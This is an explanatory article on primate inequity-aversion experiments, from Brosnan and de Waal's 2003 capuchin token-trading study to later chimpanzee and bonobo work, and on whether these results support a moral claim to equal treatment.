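# Fairness in monkeys and apes as evidence for the moral claim to equal treatment

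## What is the argument from monkeys to equal treatment?

Since 2003 primatologists have been testing how monkeys and apes react when a neighbour gets a better reward for the same task. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal ran the first of these experiments, still the best known, with brown capuchin monkeys at Emory University in Atlanta. Two capuchins sit side by side and take turns handing a small stone back to an experimenter in exchange for food. If both get cucumber, both keep trading. But if one gets a grape, which capuchins like far better, the other often keeps its stone or refuses the cucumber, and sometimes throws the cucumber out of the cage.

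Some writers have used this behaviour to argue that when two people share a reward and one gets less, that person has a moral claim to equal treatment. A monkey that objects to unequal rewards cannot have learned to do so from political philosophy or human culture, so the objection begins to look like part of human nature too. But what some capuchins did can support a claim about what people owe one another only if many other things are also true.

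### Two readings of the claim

Suppose a householder hires two gardeners, gives each a bed to weed, and pays one twice as much as the other. This is an example of parallel pay, in which a third party separately pays two individuals working side by side, each for their own task. Two fishermen who haul in a net together and divide the catch have a shared payoff, meaning one reward that both produced or both hold. Whatever one fisherman takes, the other loses, and a fisherman who gets too little has a complaint against his partner. The better-paid gardener has taken nothing from the other, so if anyone has done wrong, it is the householder.

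The capuchins were in the same position as the gardeners. The experimenter held all the food, and giving one monkey a grape did not reduce another's share of cucumber. Brosnan and de Waal acknowledged in a 2004 reply to critics that the monkeys could not change how the food was divided. A monkey that refused its cucumber went without while its neighbour kept eating grapes, so refusing widened the gap between them.

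The moral claim is usually about shared payoffs. People who argue over a firm's profits or a nation's income mostly think of the sum as something many people produced, and they ask how to divide it. Equal pay for equal work falls somewhere between separate and shared payoffs, since the employer pays each worker separately but from revenue the workers earned together. Anyone who argues from the capuchins to the distribution of wealth therefore needs a reason to think that an animal that objects to a neighbour's better reward would also object to an unequal split of a reward they earned together.

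In several studies, capuchins and apes accepted the worse food when the experimenter handed it out without giving them a task. Brosnan (2023), in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, suggests that working side by side may give the animals a sense of cooperating, which makes unequal rewards matter more to them. Brosnan also gives a more mundane explanation, that captive animals get unequal handouts all the time and may expect nothing else. Testing directly how animals treat joint earnings requires a different experiment, in which two of them earn a reward together and researchers watch how they divide it.

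### Getting less and getting more

Researchers call the reaction inequity aversion, a negative response to an unequal division in which an animal or person gives something up or refuses to take part. The term comes from economics, where Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt used it in 1999 for people who give up some of their own payoff to make the outcome more equitable. Brosnan and de Waal adopted that definition, but strictly it does not fit a capuchin whose refusal makes the division more unequal.

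Disadvantageous inequity means getting less than a partner, and advantageous inequity means getting more. An aversion to getting less is easier to explain, since anyone who wants more food has a motive to object, whereas acting on an aversion to getting more means giving up something good. The difference matters because a claim to equal treatment also makes demands on the favoured party. Brosnan grants that a dislike of getting less does not amount to a sense of fairness, which would need an interest in everyone's wellbeing. Live Science's *Monkeys Fuss Over Inequality* similarly reported, of a later capuchin study, that people regard fairness as equal treatment of themselves and others, while the capuchins' version was one-sided.

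### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument from monkeys to equal treatment runs as follows.

1. Monkeys and apes refuse a reward when a neighbour gets a better one for the same task.
2. They refuse because of what the neighbour gets.
3. The refusal expresses a norm of equal treatment.
4. People inherited this norm, or the disposition behind it, from ancestors they share with these animals.
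5. Therefore people have a claim to equal treatment.

Experiments can settle whether the animals refuse. An animal may stop trading because it is full or bored, so the experimenter has to compare unequal sessions with sessions in which both animals get the same food. The difference also has to appear in other laboratories and with other animals, and researchers still disagree about whether it does. The meta-analysis *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* pools the results of many experiments. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) reports a positive result for one of the two ape species most closely related to humans.

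A monkey could refuse cucumber for reasons other than its neighbour's reward, so further controls are needed to show that the reward is the cause. In Nautilus' *Was the Golden Rule Born in the Mind of a Monkey?* (2014), the psycholinguist Julie Sedivy asks the reader to imagine taking the second monkey away and leaving a bowl of grapes in view. The remaining monkey might still turn down cucumber, much as a two-year-old pushes away a slice of apple when there is a candy jar on the table. This is food disappointment, the rejection of a poor food because a better one is in sight, regardless of who gets it. The refusal could also be social disappointment, a protest at an experimenter who could have treated the animal better, regardless of what its partner gets. Radovanović and colleagues note that recent studies could explain chimpanzees' refusals this way.

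Another possible explanation is that the monkey had simply learned that a pebble was worth more than it thought. A reader of the group blog Crooked Timber suggested this within a week of the 2003 paper, under a post by the philosopher Chris Bertram. If a pebble can be traded for a grape, it makes no sense to trade one for cucumber. On this account the neighbour's reward does cause the refusal, but only by showing the monkey what a pebble can buy. The second step would then be true and the third false.

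The third step depends on how a norm is defined as well as on data. A norm here means a standard of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and uphold, though philosophers dispute what else it requires. A monkey that protests only on its own behalf shows only what it wants. Evidence of a norm would ideally include other behaviour too, such as a bystander objecting when another monkey gets less. De Waal (2014), in *Natural normativity*, uses a less demanding definition, adherence to an ideal or standard. Under that definition, a protest against unequal rewards already counts as normative, because it corrects a departure from the state the animals seek. Whether the same refusals show a norm can therefore depend on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* describes questions about norms in animals as equally conceptual and empirical.

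Evidence that humans inherited a sense of fairness from an ancestor shared with monkeys has to come from comparing species. Two species can share a trait because a common ancestor had it, which biologists call homology, or because similar pressures produced it more than once, which they call convergence. Sparrows and eagles both fly because their common ancestor did, whereas birds and bats evolved flight separately. The popular version of the argument assumes homology, although *You Call That Fair?*, published by National Geographic soon after the experiment, pointed out that capuchins are much more distant relatives of humans than chimpanzees are. Brosnan argues that the pattern across species rules homology out. Gorillas and orangutans are closer to humans than capuchins are, but they do not react to unequal rewards in these tasks. Squirrel monkeys belong to the same family as capuchins,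 and they do not react either when researchers test them in pairs. The primates that do react are mostly those that cooperate a lot, for example by hunting together or sharing food.

"Rules out" may be too strong, because a species that lacks a trait may have lost it. Bertram (2003), in *The genealogy of morals* and in the discussion below the post, gave the example of the ostrich, which cannot fly although the ancestor it shares with the pigeon could. Brosnan also stresses that the experiments measure only whether an animal will give up food, so an orangutan might notice the unequal rewards and eat anyway. Still, the case for a common inheritance is currently weak. If capuchins and humans evolved the trait separately, the capuchins would be evidence of what a life of cooperation tends to produce, but would reveal little about what humans inherited from an ancestor of both species.

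The last step of the argument moves from what animals and people are like to what people owe each other. No experiment can supply this step, because conclusions about what should be done don't follow from facts alone (the is-ought gap). The step needs a moral premise, such as that societies ought to honour the norms their members have inherited. That premise is far from obvious and needs its own argument.

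### Three senses of "basic morality"

People persuaded by the argument sometimes restate its conclusion by calling fairness a basic morality of the species. This can mean that fairness is universal, inherited, or binding, and each claim needs its own support.

A universal norm is one found in every human society. There is good evidence that the dislike of getting less is universal. According to *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, children as young as four in every culture studied so far will give something up to reject a division that leaves them with less. The dislike of getting more is less widespread. Brosnan cites a study of children in seven cultures that found it in only three, where it was weaker than the dislike of getting less.

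A behaviour can be universal without being inherited. Every society cooks its food, for example, but every child has to learn how. Even if a disposition is both universal and inherited, it doesn't follow that anyone is obliged to act on it. Parents everywhere favour their own children over strangers, and the habit is surely older than humanity, but a judge ought not to act on it in court. Speakers who conclude that something is owed because it is deeply rooted have usually changed what they mean by "basic".

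### The monkeys in public debate

People began using the experiment politically within days. Bertram quotes Adam Cohen's *New York Times* piece "What the Monkeys Can Teach Humans About Making America Fairer". Cohen warned against reading too much into the feeding habits of ten research monkeys. But he also discussed them alongside the failed trade talks in Cancún and the combined $955 billion of the 400 richest Americans, and saw in the monkeys' behavior "a glimmer of hope from the primate gene pool".

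Replies came just as quickly. The journalist Radley Balko remarked that a monkey truly committed to fairness would refuse the grape. Bertram repeated the remark and added that the behaviour of ancestors or evolutionary relatives cannot justify any principle, though people who already believe in justice might take some comfort from it.

The experiment gained new attention through a video clip that de Waal (2011) showed in *Moral behavior in animals*, a talk with more than five and a half million views on TED's own site. The clip showed a capuchin throwing away its cucumber. In November 2011, when de Waal gave the talk, the Occupy Wall Street movement was protesting against economic inequality in New York. "So this is basically the Wall Street protest that you see here," he told the audience, which laughed and applauded. Nautilus reported that by 2014 people were using the clip to argue about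 whether inequality harms economies and citizens. Sedivy described the lesson an activist might draw from it, that equal effort deserves equal pay and that a society that ignores this is tampering with an instinct.

The Wall Street comparison is partly apt, since both the monkey and the protesters object to getting less. But it mixes the two readings of the claim, because the protesters complained about how a whole economy divides what it produces, while the monkey objected to how one experimenter rewarded it.

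De Waal used the same talk to answer critics. He said one philosopher had written in to say that monkeys could not have a sense of fairness because fairness was an invention of the French Revolution. Another critic, like Balko, had demanded that the favoured animal refuse its grape. De Waal replied that Brosnan had since seen a few pairs of chimpanzees in which the favoured partner refused the grape until the other got one too. If that result holds up, it answers the objection for some chimpanzees, but not for the capuchins in the video. In *Revisiting Brosnan and de Waal 2003* (Sridhar, 2020), an interview recorded in 2016, Brosnan said that later work had found no such reaction in capuchins.

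De Waal was more guarded in print. In *Frans de Waal on the human primate*, he observed that the rich seldom protest that they earn too much, and he called resentment the most recognisable emotion behind fairness. A child who shouts "That's not fair!" over a slice of pizza is thinking of their own slice. De Waal also conceded that things get "extremely political" once someone claims evolutionary backing for a desire for income equality.

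### Brosnan and de Waal's own claim

Brosnan and de Waal have mostly claimed much less than their popularisers. In their 2004 reply, they wrote that they were looking for evolutionary precursors of inequity aversion, not trying to show a human response to inequality in capuchins. They named three precursors: recognising that rewards and efforts differ between individuals, tending to react when another gets a better reward for a task, and sacrificing something to change what another gets. Their experiment mainly concerned the second. Brosnan told Sridhar that they had never claimed monkeys have a sense of fairness, and that the news media had framed the result that way.

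Emory University contributed to the media's interpretation with its press release, *Yerkes Researchers First to Recognize Sense of Fairness in Nonhuman Primates*, which credited Brosnan and de Waal with being the first to confirm a sense of fairness outside humans. In a 2011 talk, de Waal also listed a sense of fairness among the ingredients of morality that other primates have.

De Waal later took a still more modest position, saying in Emory University's *Evolution of responses to (un)fairness* (2014), "We don't think animals or humans are necessarily interested in fairness per se." On this view, they want to keep good relations, and they watch how rewards are divided because a partner who keeps getting less may stop cooperating. If so, equal shares are a means to continued cooperation, and it is hard to see how the evidence could support a claim to equal treatment for someone whose cooperation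 nobody needs.

Neither de Waal nor Brosnan asserts the final step of the argument. De Waal agrees with many philosophers that it is hard, "perhaps impossible", to reason from how things are to how they ought to be. He holds only that biology can help explain why people favour some outcomes over others, and that a workable morality has to suit the species it is for. Brosnan draws only practical lessons for law and institutions. Capuchins cooperate poorly with a partner who keeps taking the better share, even on occasions when the rewards are equal, so the greedy partner ends up with less food. Brosnan infers that a history of unfair treatment may ruin cooperation among people too, harming those who had been gaining from it. That gives legislators a reason to worry about inequality whether or not anyone has a moral claim to equal treatment.

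## What did the capuchins refuse, and why?

The 2003 experiment gave clear evidence for the first step of the argument, at least in five monkeys. It gave much weaker evidence that the monkeys refused because of the neighbour's reward, and most later experiments tried to improve on that evidence.

### The 2003 experiment

Brosnan and de Waal first tested five female and five male capuchins with equal and unequal rewards. Only the females' behavior differed between the two conditions, so the main experiment, published as *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), used only the five females. All of them had at least two years' practice at trading, and monkeys in the colony normally handed back the stone in more than 95% of trials.

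Two females sat in adjoining compartments separated by mesh, so each could see the other's trades. Brosnan gave a monkey a piece of granite two or three centimetres across, held out an open palm and waited for up to a minute. If the monkey put the stone in the palm, Brosnan took a piece of food from a transparent bowl in view of both animals and handed it over. The monkeys alternated, with the partner going before the subject, until each had had 25 turns. Each subject had two sessions in each of four conditions, on different days.

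The subject always worked for a quarter of a slice of cucumber. The conditions differed in what happened next door.

| Condition | On the partner's side | Trades the subject refused |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | Partner trades a stone for cucumber | about 5% |
| Unequal pay | Partner trades a stone for a grape | about 40% |
| Partner paid without working | Partner gets a grape for nothing | about 80% |
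| Grape with no partner | Brosnan puts a grape in the empty compartment | about 45% |

These percentages follow from the rounded rates of completed trades in Emory University's press release. Science News' *Unfair Trade* (2003) reported that in a session of 25 trades, a subject refused 10 on average when its partner traded for grapes, and about 20 when its partner got them without trading.

In about 45% of refusals, the monkey failed to return the stone. In the rest, it handed over the stone but then would not take or eat the cucumber. Rejecting the cucumber is more surprising, because the monkey had already traded its stone for it and ate cucumber readily in sessions where both monkeys received the same food. Brosnan and de Waal also timed the trades and found that when monkeys given the worse food did trade, they traded faster than in the equal sessions. They found this hard to interpret,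 although they took it to rule out the idea that the mere presence of grapes had distracted the monkeys.

The differences among the four conditions were too large to put down to chance (p < 0.001), but mainly because the condition with equal rewards differed from the other three. The monkeys refused at almost the same rate whether the grape went to a neighbour or to no one, and those are the two conditions that matter most for social comparison.

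### Grapes that nobody received

The psychologist Clive Wynne raised this problem in *Nature* in 2004. According to Fletcher's account of the objection in *Attending to the Outcome of Others* (2008), the monkeys refused 43% of trades when a partner was getting grapes and 49% when the grape went into an empty compartment. (Emory's figures are slightly lower because the university rounded them.) Nobody was better off than the subject in the empty-compartment sessions, so inequity could not explain those refusals. If monkeys refuse cucumber just as often when nobody gets the grape, a partner getting it seems to have no additional effect.

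Wynne attributed the refusals to food disappointment, a subject on which Brosnan and de Waal had themselves cited a 1928 experiment by Otto Tinklepaugh. *Inequity aversion in dogs* (McGetrick and Range, 2018) expands on another flaw that Wynne noticed. The sessions with equal rewards had no grapes, so switching to unequal rewards changed both what the neighbour got and whether there were any grapes to see.

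Brosnan and de Waal had already argued in 2003 that the averages hid a difference. They compared the first 15 trials of each session with the last 10. Subjects refused more often as the session went on if a partner was getting grapes, but less often if the grapes piled up next door with no partner there. With only five animals, however, the statistical test they used could not give a p-value below 0.06, so the difference could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

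*Brosnan and de Waal reply* (2004) reanalysed the same data by fitting a straight line to the refusals across trials in each condition and comparing the slopes. Refusals fell in the empty-compartment sessions and rose in both conditions in which a partner got grapes, and this time the difference in slopes was highly significant (F = 28.71 with 2 and 69 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). The paper concluded that capuchins distinguish between a grape that another monkey eats and one that is merely visible.

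This answers part of Wynne's objection, because something about the partner's presence changed how refusals developed over a session. But the 69 degrees of freedom are what one would expect if the analysis used 25 trial averages from each of three conditions (75 data points, minus the six numbers needed to describe three lines). All 75 points would then come from the same five monkeys. Such an analysis can show that these five behaved differently across conditions, but it provides little evidence about whether other capuchins would.

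Over a session, refusals rose when a partner was eating grapes and fell when the grapes were unclaimed, but the two averages were about the same. Early in the session, the monkeys must therefore have refused more often in front of unclaimed grapes than beside a partner eating them. They didn't need a partner to start refusing, and at most the partner kept them refusing.

Even that isn't certain, because the two kinds of session differed in other ways. In the empty-compartment sessions the subject was alone, and Brosnan and de Waal suggested in 2003 that this might have made it easier to settle for cucumber. The subject may also have lost interest in a heap of grapes that never moved, whereas a partner eating a fresh grape every turn would keep drawing its attention to grapes. Refusals rose slightly even over the course of the equal-reward sessions, where neither monkey got a grape, though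 with so few animals this could easily have been chance (p = 0.25). If that rise was real, boredom or a full stomach could explain some of the rise under unequal rewards. The 2004 analysis did not include the equal-reward sessions.

### Two experiments without a task

Wynne's objection concerned grapes the monkeys could see. In 2006 Peter Roma and colleagues suggested that the monkeys might have been reacting to grapes they had eaten before. In the 2003 experiment the same females served as both subjects and partners, so a monkey that refused cucumber one day might have been getting grapes in an earlier session. Animals used to a good reward often reject a worse one, a reaction psychologists call the frustration effect.

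Roma's team tested eight females in four pairs and kept their roles fixed. In some phases, one monkey took a grape from the experimenter's hand while the other, the witness, watched. The experimenter then offered the witness cucumber. In other phases, both got cucumber. Witnesses rarely rejected cucumber, and were no more likely to reject it when their partner had just had a grape. The monkeys that had been getting grapes rejected cucumber more often than the witnesses did.

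Brosnan and de Waal (2006), in *Partial Support From a Nonreplication*, replied that this was not a replication, because the monkeys got food without having to do a task. They also objected to how Roma's team had compared its witnesses' rejection rate, about 15%, with a 2003 figure of 45%. The 2003 figure included stones that monkeys failed to return, and the rate for rejected cucumber alone was 25%.

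Both criticisms are fair. Brosnan and de Waal also argued, less convincingly, that Roma's results partly supported their own, since the witnesses' 15% was close to the roughly 20% among monkeys that had been getting grapes. The witnesses rejected cucumber at much the same rate whether or not their partners had grapes, so there is little reason to treat the 15% as a response to inequity.

Brosnan and de Waal had better evidence against frustration in their own records. Three of their five females had a session with unequal rewards before they ever received a grape in the experiment. Those three refused about as often as the two that had already had grapes, and their refusals did not change after a turn as the favoured partner. Brosnan and de Waal accepted that statistics were meaningless with groups of three and two. The comparison makes it less likely that earlier grapes caused the refusals,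 but it doesn't address Wynne's point about grapes in plain view.

Dubreuil, Gentile and Visalberghi (2006) tested that point directly in *Are capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella) inequity averse?* They worked in Rome with six capuchins, according to Schweinfurth and Call's survey of research on the species, *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity*. Again, the monkeys did not have to work for the food. When a partner received the better food and ate it, the subject behaved just as it did in the control condition. Dubreuil and colleagues attributed the refusals they saw to frustration at seeing a better food and not getting it. They thought that watching a partner eat made a monkey more willing to accept the poorer food. Fletcher notes that other work on capuchins makes this plausible, because animals often eat more when others are eating nearby. If so, a neighbour with a grape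 has two opposite effects on a monkey's willingness to accept the poorer food, and an experiment measures only their net effect.

### Two experiments with a task

Megan van Wolkenten, working with Brosnan and de Waal, ran the trading task again in 2007 with 13 capuchins, four of them male. *Envious capuchin monkeys react badly to raw deals* (Yong, 2009) reports that the monkeys completed about 90% of trades when both got the same reward, whether that was grape or cucumber. Showing them the reward in advance made no difference. When a monkey worked for cucumber while its partner got grapes, it completed 80% of trades, and it refused more often as the session went on. Whether a monkey had received a grape or a cucumber in the previous round did not affect its willingness to trade.

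This experiment answered Wynne better than the 2004 reply did. The experimenters varied whether the better food was in view, so they could separate the effect of seeing grapes from the effect of seeing a partner get them. Monkeys that could see better food still worked for cucumber as long as their partners were working for cucumber too. The experiment also counts against the frustration effect as an explanation for the refusals, at least from one trade to the next.

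But the reaction was far smaller than in 2003. Unequal rewards raised refusals from about 5% to about 40% in the first experiment, and from about 10% to about 20% in this one. Monkeys offered the worse reward still accepted it about four times out of five, which is probably more often than someone who knows only de Waal's video clip would guess.

In 2009 Alan Silberberg, who had worked with Roma, ran another test with Visalberghi and other colleagues in Rome. The 11 female monkeys sat side by side and traded tokens, as in the original 2003 experiment, so Brosnan and de Waal's complaint about the missing task did not apply. The main change was that they never switched roles. Each witness always traded for the poorer food, while its partner traded for the same food in some sessions and for a better one in others. The partner's reward had no effect on whether the witness traded, or on how quickly.

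Silberberg and colleagues took this to mean that the apparent reaction to inequity depends on procedures that frustrate the monkeys, such as moving them from the favoured role to the unfavoured one. Their experiment is good evidence that these 11 capuchins did not mind what their neighbours got, but poor evidence that frustration explains why other capuchins seemed to mind. The monkeys that sometimes got better food showed no sign of frustration when they went back to the poorer kind, and the team had to suggest that frustration in monkeys comes and goes.

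A third laboratory had also found no evidence of inequity aversion. Fontenot, Watson and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Food Preferences on Token Exchange and Behavioural Responses to Inequality*, tested five females and compared unequal sessions with sessions in which the better food went into an empty cage. The partner's presence made no difference to whether a monkey accepted the poorer food. The researchers concluded that capuchins are unlikely to be averse to inequity.

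### Why the task matters

The capuchin studies agree about what happens when an experimenter simply hands out unequal food. Schweinfurth and Call found five such datasets (a dataset is one experiment or task within a published study), and none showed inequity aversion. One came from de Waal's own research centre, where Dindo and de Waal tested 12 females in 2007. So the use of free food by sceptical laboratories can't be the only reason results differ between monkeys that work for food and monkeys that don't.

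Schweinfurth and Call take this as evidence against food disappointment. A monkey that gets free cucumber can see its neighbour's grapes as well as one that has to trade for its cucumber. If seeing grapes were enough to make cucumber unacceptable, both monkeys should refuse it. Since only the monkey that has to trade ever does, they argue, frustration over the food can't be the whole explanation.

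The argument works against the simplest version of food disappointment. But besides changing the monkey's sense of having earned something, taking away the task removes one of the two ways to refuse, because a monkey with no stone can't withhold it. In 2003 withheld stones made up nearly half of all refusals, so an experiment with free food would have missed them. Handing over a stone also takes some effort, and a monkey might stop making that effort for cucumber when something better seems to be available, even if it doesn't compare itself with anyone.

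We would expect the same pattern if the monkey had learned what a stone is worth, since a monkey that gets free food has no stone to hold on to. This explains less well why some monkeys handed over the stone and then rejected the cucumber, since by then they had nothing left to bargain with.

The high rate of refusal when partners got free grapes is weaker evidence than it looks that capuchins compare their work with a neighbour's, because a monkey that sees grapes being given away might keep its stone and wait for a free one. Van Wolkenten's experiment included a more useful comparison, in which both monkeys got cucumber but only the subject had to trade for it. The subject completed about 90% of trades when it had to hand over one stone and 75% when it had to hand over three. It completed the fewest when it had to do extra work for cucumber while its partner got free grapes.

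So a partner that did no work did not in itself bother the monkeys much. Three stones may just have been too much to give for a piece of cucumber, and van Wolkenten and colleagues acknowledged that effort might have had its effect without the monkeys comparing themselves with their partners. Unequal work also made no difference when both monkeys were getting grapes, and Yong wrote that they were then willing to do whatever it took.

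### Seventeen studies compared

Schweinfurth and Call wanted to know why the capuchin results conflict so much. They found 17 studies and sorted most of the results by task.

| Task | Datasets showing inequity aversion | Datasets not showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Trading tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Pulling a bar or drawer | 4 | 1 |
| Free food | 0 | 5 |

(The summary table in their chapter lists one fewer negative result for token trading than the text does.) The pulling tasks look the most favourable, but in most of them the monkey chooses how to divide food between itself and a partner, which is different from refusing a bad deal. The results for the behaviour in the famous video are evenly split between positive and negative.

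The median study had eight animals. Individual capuchins vary a good deal in how they respond, so in samples this small one or two unusual monkeys can create or hide an effect. The apparent difference between the sexes in 2003 is one example. In 2018 Talbot and colleagues found a reaction to poorer food in two groups of capuchins that together had 12 males and one female.

The results differ more between laboratories than between tasks. The Yerkes center at Emory and the Language Research Center at Georgia State University, where Brosnan now works, reported positive results for token trading. The laboratory in Rome found no effect in three tasks. Schweinfurth and Call think it unlikely that unconscious bias in designing, analysing or publishing studies explains the pattern, because several laboratories have had positive results.

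In their survey, every positive result from token trading comes from a study that Brosnan or de Waal co-wrote, and every negative one comes from other researchers. The survey therefore contains no independent replication of the 2003 result using the same task. This doesn't show that the original team was mistaken. Its monkeys had long experience of trading, for example, whereas a negative study at Yale used four capuchins and gave them three short training phases.

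De Waal suggested to Schweinfurth and Call that monkeys may be more likely to react when they sit side by side than when they face each other. Most of the studies with positive results did seat them side by side. But so did Silberberg's study, which did not get a positive result, and three drawer-pulling studies got positive results with monkeys face to face.

Schweinfurth and Call then asked the researchers how they kept their animals, and obtained information covering 13 of the 17 studies. Familiarity between partners and the size of the social group did not explain the results, but feeding partly did. Three laboratories found inequity aversion in monkeys that had eaten, or still had food available, before a test, and three found none in monkeys that had not eaten. A seventh laboratory did not fit this pattern. It fed its monkeys in the evening, tested them first thing in the morning and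 still found inequity aversion. However, its monkeys usually received the rest of their daily ration when they returned to their home cage, and may have learned to expect it.

Of two colonies at a single facility, the one with constant access to food showed inequity aversion and the one without constant access did not. Schweinfurth and Call suggest that inequity aversion may be a trait of monkeys "who can 'afford' it", since a hungry capuchin will take the cucumber whatever its neighbour is eating.

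They warn that this is based on only five facilities and that nobody has yet tested it by changing how a colony is fed. If they are right, some of the negative results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a monkey too hungry to turn down any food can't show whether it objects to its neighbour getting something better. But a full stomach makes it easier for a monkey to reject cucumber for any reason, whether because its neighbour has a grape or because there are grapes in the room. Feeding might therefore explain when capuchins refuse without showing which of these is the reason.

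### Poor food and larger groups

Later work from Brosnan's group has focused more on what the refusing monkey itself receives. In *The influence of reward quality and quantity and spatial proximity* (2018), Talbot, Parrish and colleagues varied both the kind of food and the amount. Capuchins reacted when a partner got a better kind of food, but not when a partner got more of the same food. This is hard to explain by a general dislike of inequality, because a monkey with one piece of food beside a partner with several is also getting less. The capuchins refused mainly when their own food was of low value, regardless of the gap between what they got and what they might have expected.

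In *The Effects of an Experimenter on the Response to Inequity* (2014), Sara Price, a student of Brosnan's, examined whether the monkeys were responding to the experimenter. Price found that refusals depended on the monkey's own reward, not on the partner's reward or the experimenter's actions. This result counts against both social disappointment and social comparison as explanations. It appeared in a thesis and is not among the 17 studies that Schweinfurth and Call surveyed, which illustrates how a count of published papers can miss negative findings.

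Nearly all of these experiments separated two monkeys from their group and shut them in adjoining compartments. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of funded projects, nobody knew whether capuchins would still object to unequal rewards in a more natural setting. The plan was to test intact groups, both in captivity at Georgia State and in the wild at Iguazú. Martínez and Brosnan (2025), in *Capuchin monkeys' responses to inequity in a group context*, studied the question in groups instead of isolated pairs. The change matters because a capuchin in a group, unlike one in a test compartment, can walk off, beg from the monkey with the grape, sit with another monkey and see what several others are getting.

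In 2026 Martínez and colleagues published a similar study of 27 chimpanzees, in which any member of a group could come and trade. The chimpanzees objected to getting less than others when their own food was of low value, but rarely rejected food of medium or high value. Martínez and colleagues think this may explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies, because an experimenter whose "poor" food is still fairly good might see no refusals.

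## Do great apes object to unequal pay?

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans, so their reactions to unequal pay are better evidence about human ancestry than those of capuchins. Researchers have tested both with the token exchange task. Chimpanzees in two American colonies often refused to trade when a neighbour got better food, while chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo in Germany kept trading. A later experiment at Leipzig suggested that chimpanzees that refuse are objecting to the experimenter and do not compare themselves with their neighbour at all. Bonobos may be different.

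### Chimpanzees that refused

Brosnan, Schiff and de Waal published the first token exchange experiment with chimpanzees in 2005. Of their 20 animals, ten came from a group that had lived together for at least 30 years, six came from a group formed eight years earlier, and four lived in pairs. According to BioEd Online's *All's fair between friendly chimps* (2005), those in the long-established group ignored a neighbour's better reward, while those in the newer group and the pairs reacted strongly. De Waal compared the long-established group to married couples, who "do not keep track of every little favour they do each other".

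The apparent effect of familiarity could instead be a sex difference, because nine of the ten animals in the old group were female, compared with two of the six in the newer group. The 2005 experiment found no sex difference, but the next one did.

Brosnan, Talbot and colleagues (2010), in *Mechanisms underlying the response to inequitable outcomes in chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes*, tested ten male and six female chimpanzees at a research centre in Bastrop, Texas. Two animals of the same sex shared a den and took turns handing back a piece of plastic pipe, 25 times each per session. The poor reward was a piece of carrot and the good one was a grape. Buckets of both foods stayed in view throughout, and each pair went through the conditions in random order. Neither the sight of grapes nor the order of the sessions could therefore explain a difference between equal and unequal rewards.

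All ten male chimpanzees refused more often when their partner was trading for grapes than when both animals were trading for carrot (p = 0.005). (The test statistic is the largest possible for ten animals, so every male must have changed in the same direction.) The females showed no such difference. They refused most in a control condition in which the experimenter held up a grape until the chimpanzee gestured towards it, put it back, and then gave carrot in exchange for the pipe. Their refusals look like disappointment with the food. The males refused less often in this control than when their partner was trading for grapes.

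Brosnan and colleagues suggest that males have more reason than females to watch what others get, because wild male chimpanzees spend their days together and rely on alliances, while females mostly forage with only their offspring. They also found that the higher-ranking animal in a pair tended to refuse more. A dominant male that stops trading because a subordinate is getting grapes might be defending a privilege rather than demanding equality.

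The chimpanzees seemed to care about the food and not the work. They didn't refuse more often when their partner got the same food without trading for it, or when they had to wait an extra ten seconds for their own grape. Someone who believed in equal pay for equal work would also object to a partner getting the same pay for less work.

When the experimenter gave out the same unequal foods as gifts, all ten males refused less often than when they had to trade. The Bastrop chimpanzees had a particular reason to accept unequal gifts, because their keepers gave dominant animals extra treats for not stealing food from subordinates at mealtimes. The comparison also has the same weakness as with capuchins, because these chimpanzees mostly refused by not returning the pipe.

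### Refusing the better deal

The Texas experiment also found, unexpectedly, that chimpanzees trading for grapes refused more often when their partner got only carrot than when the partner got grapes too (p = 0.008). *Inequity aversion in dogs* cites this as an exception to the general finding that animals do not mind getting more than a partner. The result is also the best experimental answer to Balko's complaint that a monkey committed to fairness would turn down the grape.

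Brosnan and de Waal (2014) regard objecting to getting more than a partner as part of a complete sense of fairness, and say that researchers have so far found it only in humans and apes. They suggest that the favoured animal foresees its partner's resentment and gives up some food now to keep a valuable relationship.

The Texas data give only weak support to that idea. Only two of the favoured chimpanzees ever refused a grape. In most refusals, the chimpanzee did not complete the trade, which left its partner with only the carrot. When the grapes were gifts, only one animal turned any down, and it did so four times. Brosnan and colleagues acknowledged that the favoured animals might have been concerned for their partner or afraid of retaliation. Fear is plausible here because no barrier separated a chimpanzee with a grape from a neighbour that had just been given carrot. The 2005 experiment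 had found no such reaction.

### Apes that kept trading

The results from Leipzig were different. In 2006, *Are apes really inequity averse?*, by Bräuer, Call and Tomasello, extended the question to all four kinds of great ape (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans). The apes received food without having to do anything for it. When a neighbour got better food, they ignored fewer pieces of their own food and stayed longer, and the chimpanzees begged more vigorously. One would not expect these reactions from animals that resent a poor deal. The researchers concluded that seeing another ape get good food had led the subjects to expect some themselves.

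Because the apes had no task, Brosnan and de Waal could object as they had to the capuchin experiments with free food. The Leipzig team therefore switched to tokens in *Are Apes Inequity Averse?* (Bräuer, Call and Tomasello, 2009). They tested six chimpanzees, five bonobos and four orangutans, pairing each animal with every other member of its species in the study.

The Leipzig study also corrected two problems with the 2005 experiment, in which the chimpanzees went through the conditions in a fixed order, starting with equal pay, and saw no grapes during the equal-pay sessions. They might have begun refusing when the grapes first appeared and stopped by the time they reached the final control condition. At Leipzig, both foods were always visible and the order varied between pairs.

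Across the three species, the apes did not refuse significantly more often under unequal pay (p = 0.217). None of the six chimpanzees did so, compared with two of the four orangutans and all five bonobos. Bräuer and colleagues noted that a larger sample was unlikely to reveal the effect in chimpanzees, because the small difference they found was in the opposite direction to the one expected.

Their criticisms do not explain the positive result in Texas, where the grapes were also visible and the order was also random. But the Leipzig apes were in separate cages on either side of a booth, while the Texas chimpanzees sat together. Also, only two of the Leipzig chimpanzees were male, and in Texas only the males had reacted to unequal pay.

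The poor food at Leipzig may also have been too appealing to refuse. If an animal would not trade for carrot in a preliminary test, the experimenters gave its pair apple instead, which made refusal less likely among the animals most inclined to refuse. The chimpanzees then hardly refused under any condition. In the 2026 group study by Martínez and colleagues, chimpanzees rarely rejected anything but low-value food, which makes this explanation more plausible. Relationships between the animals mattered in that study too.

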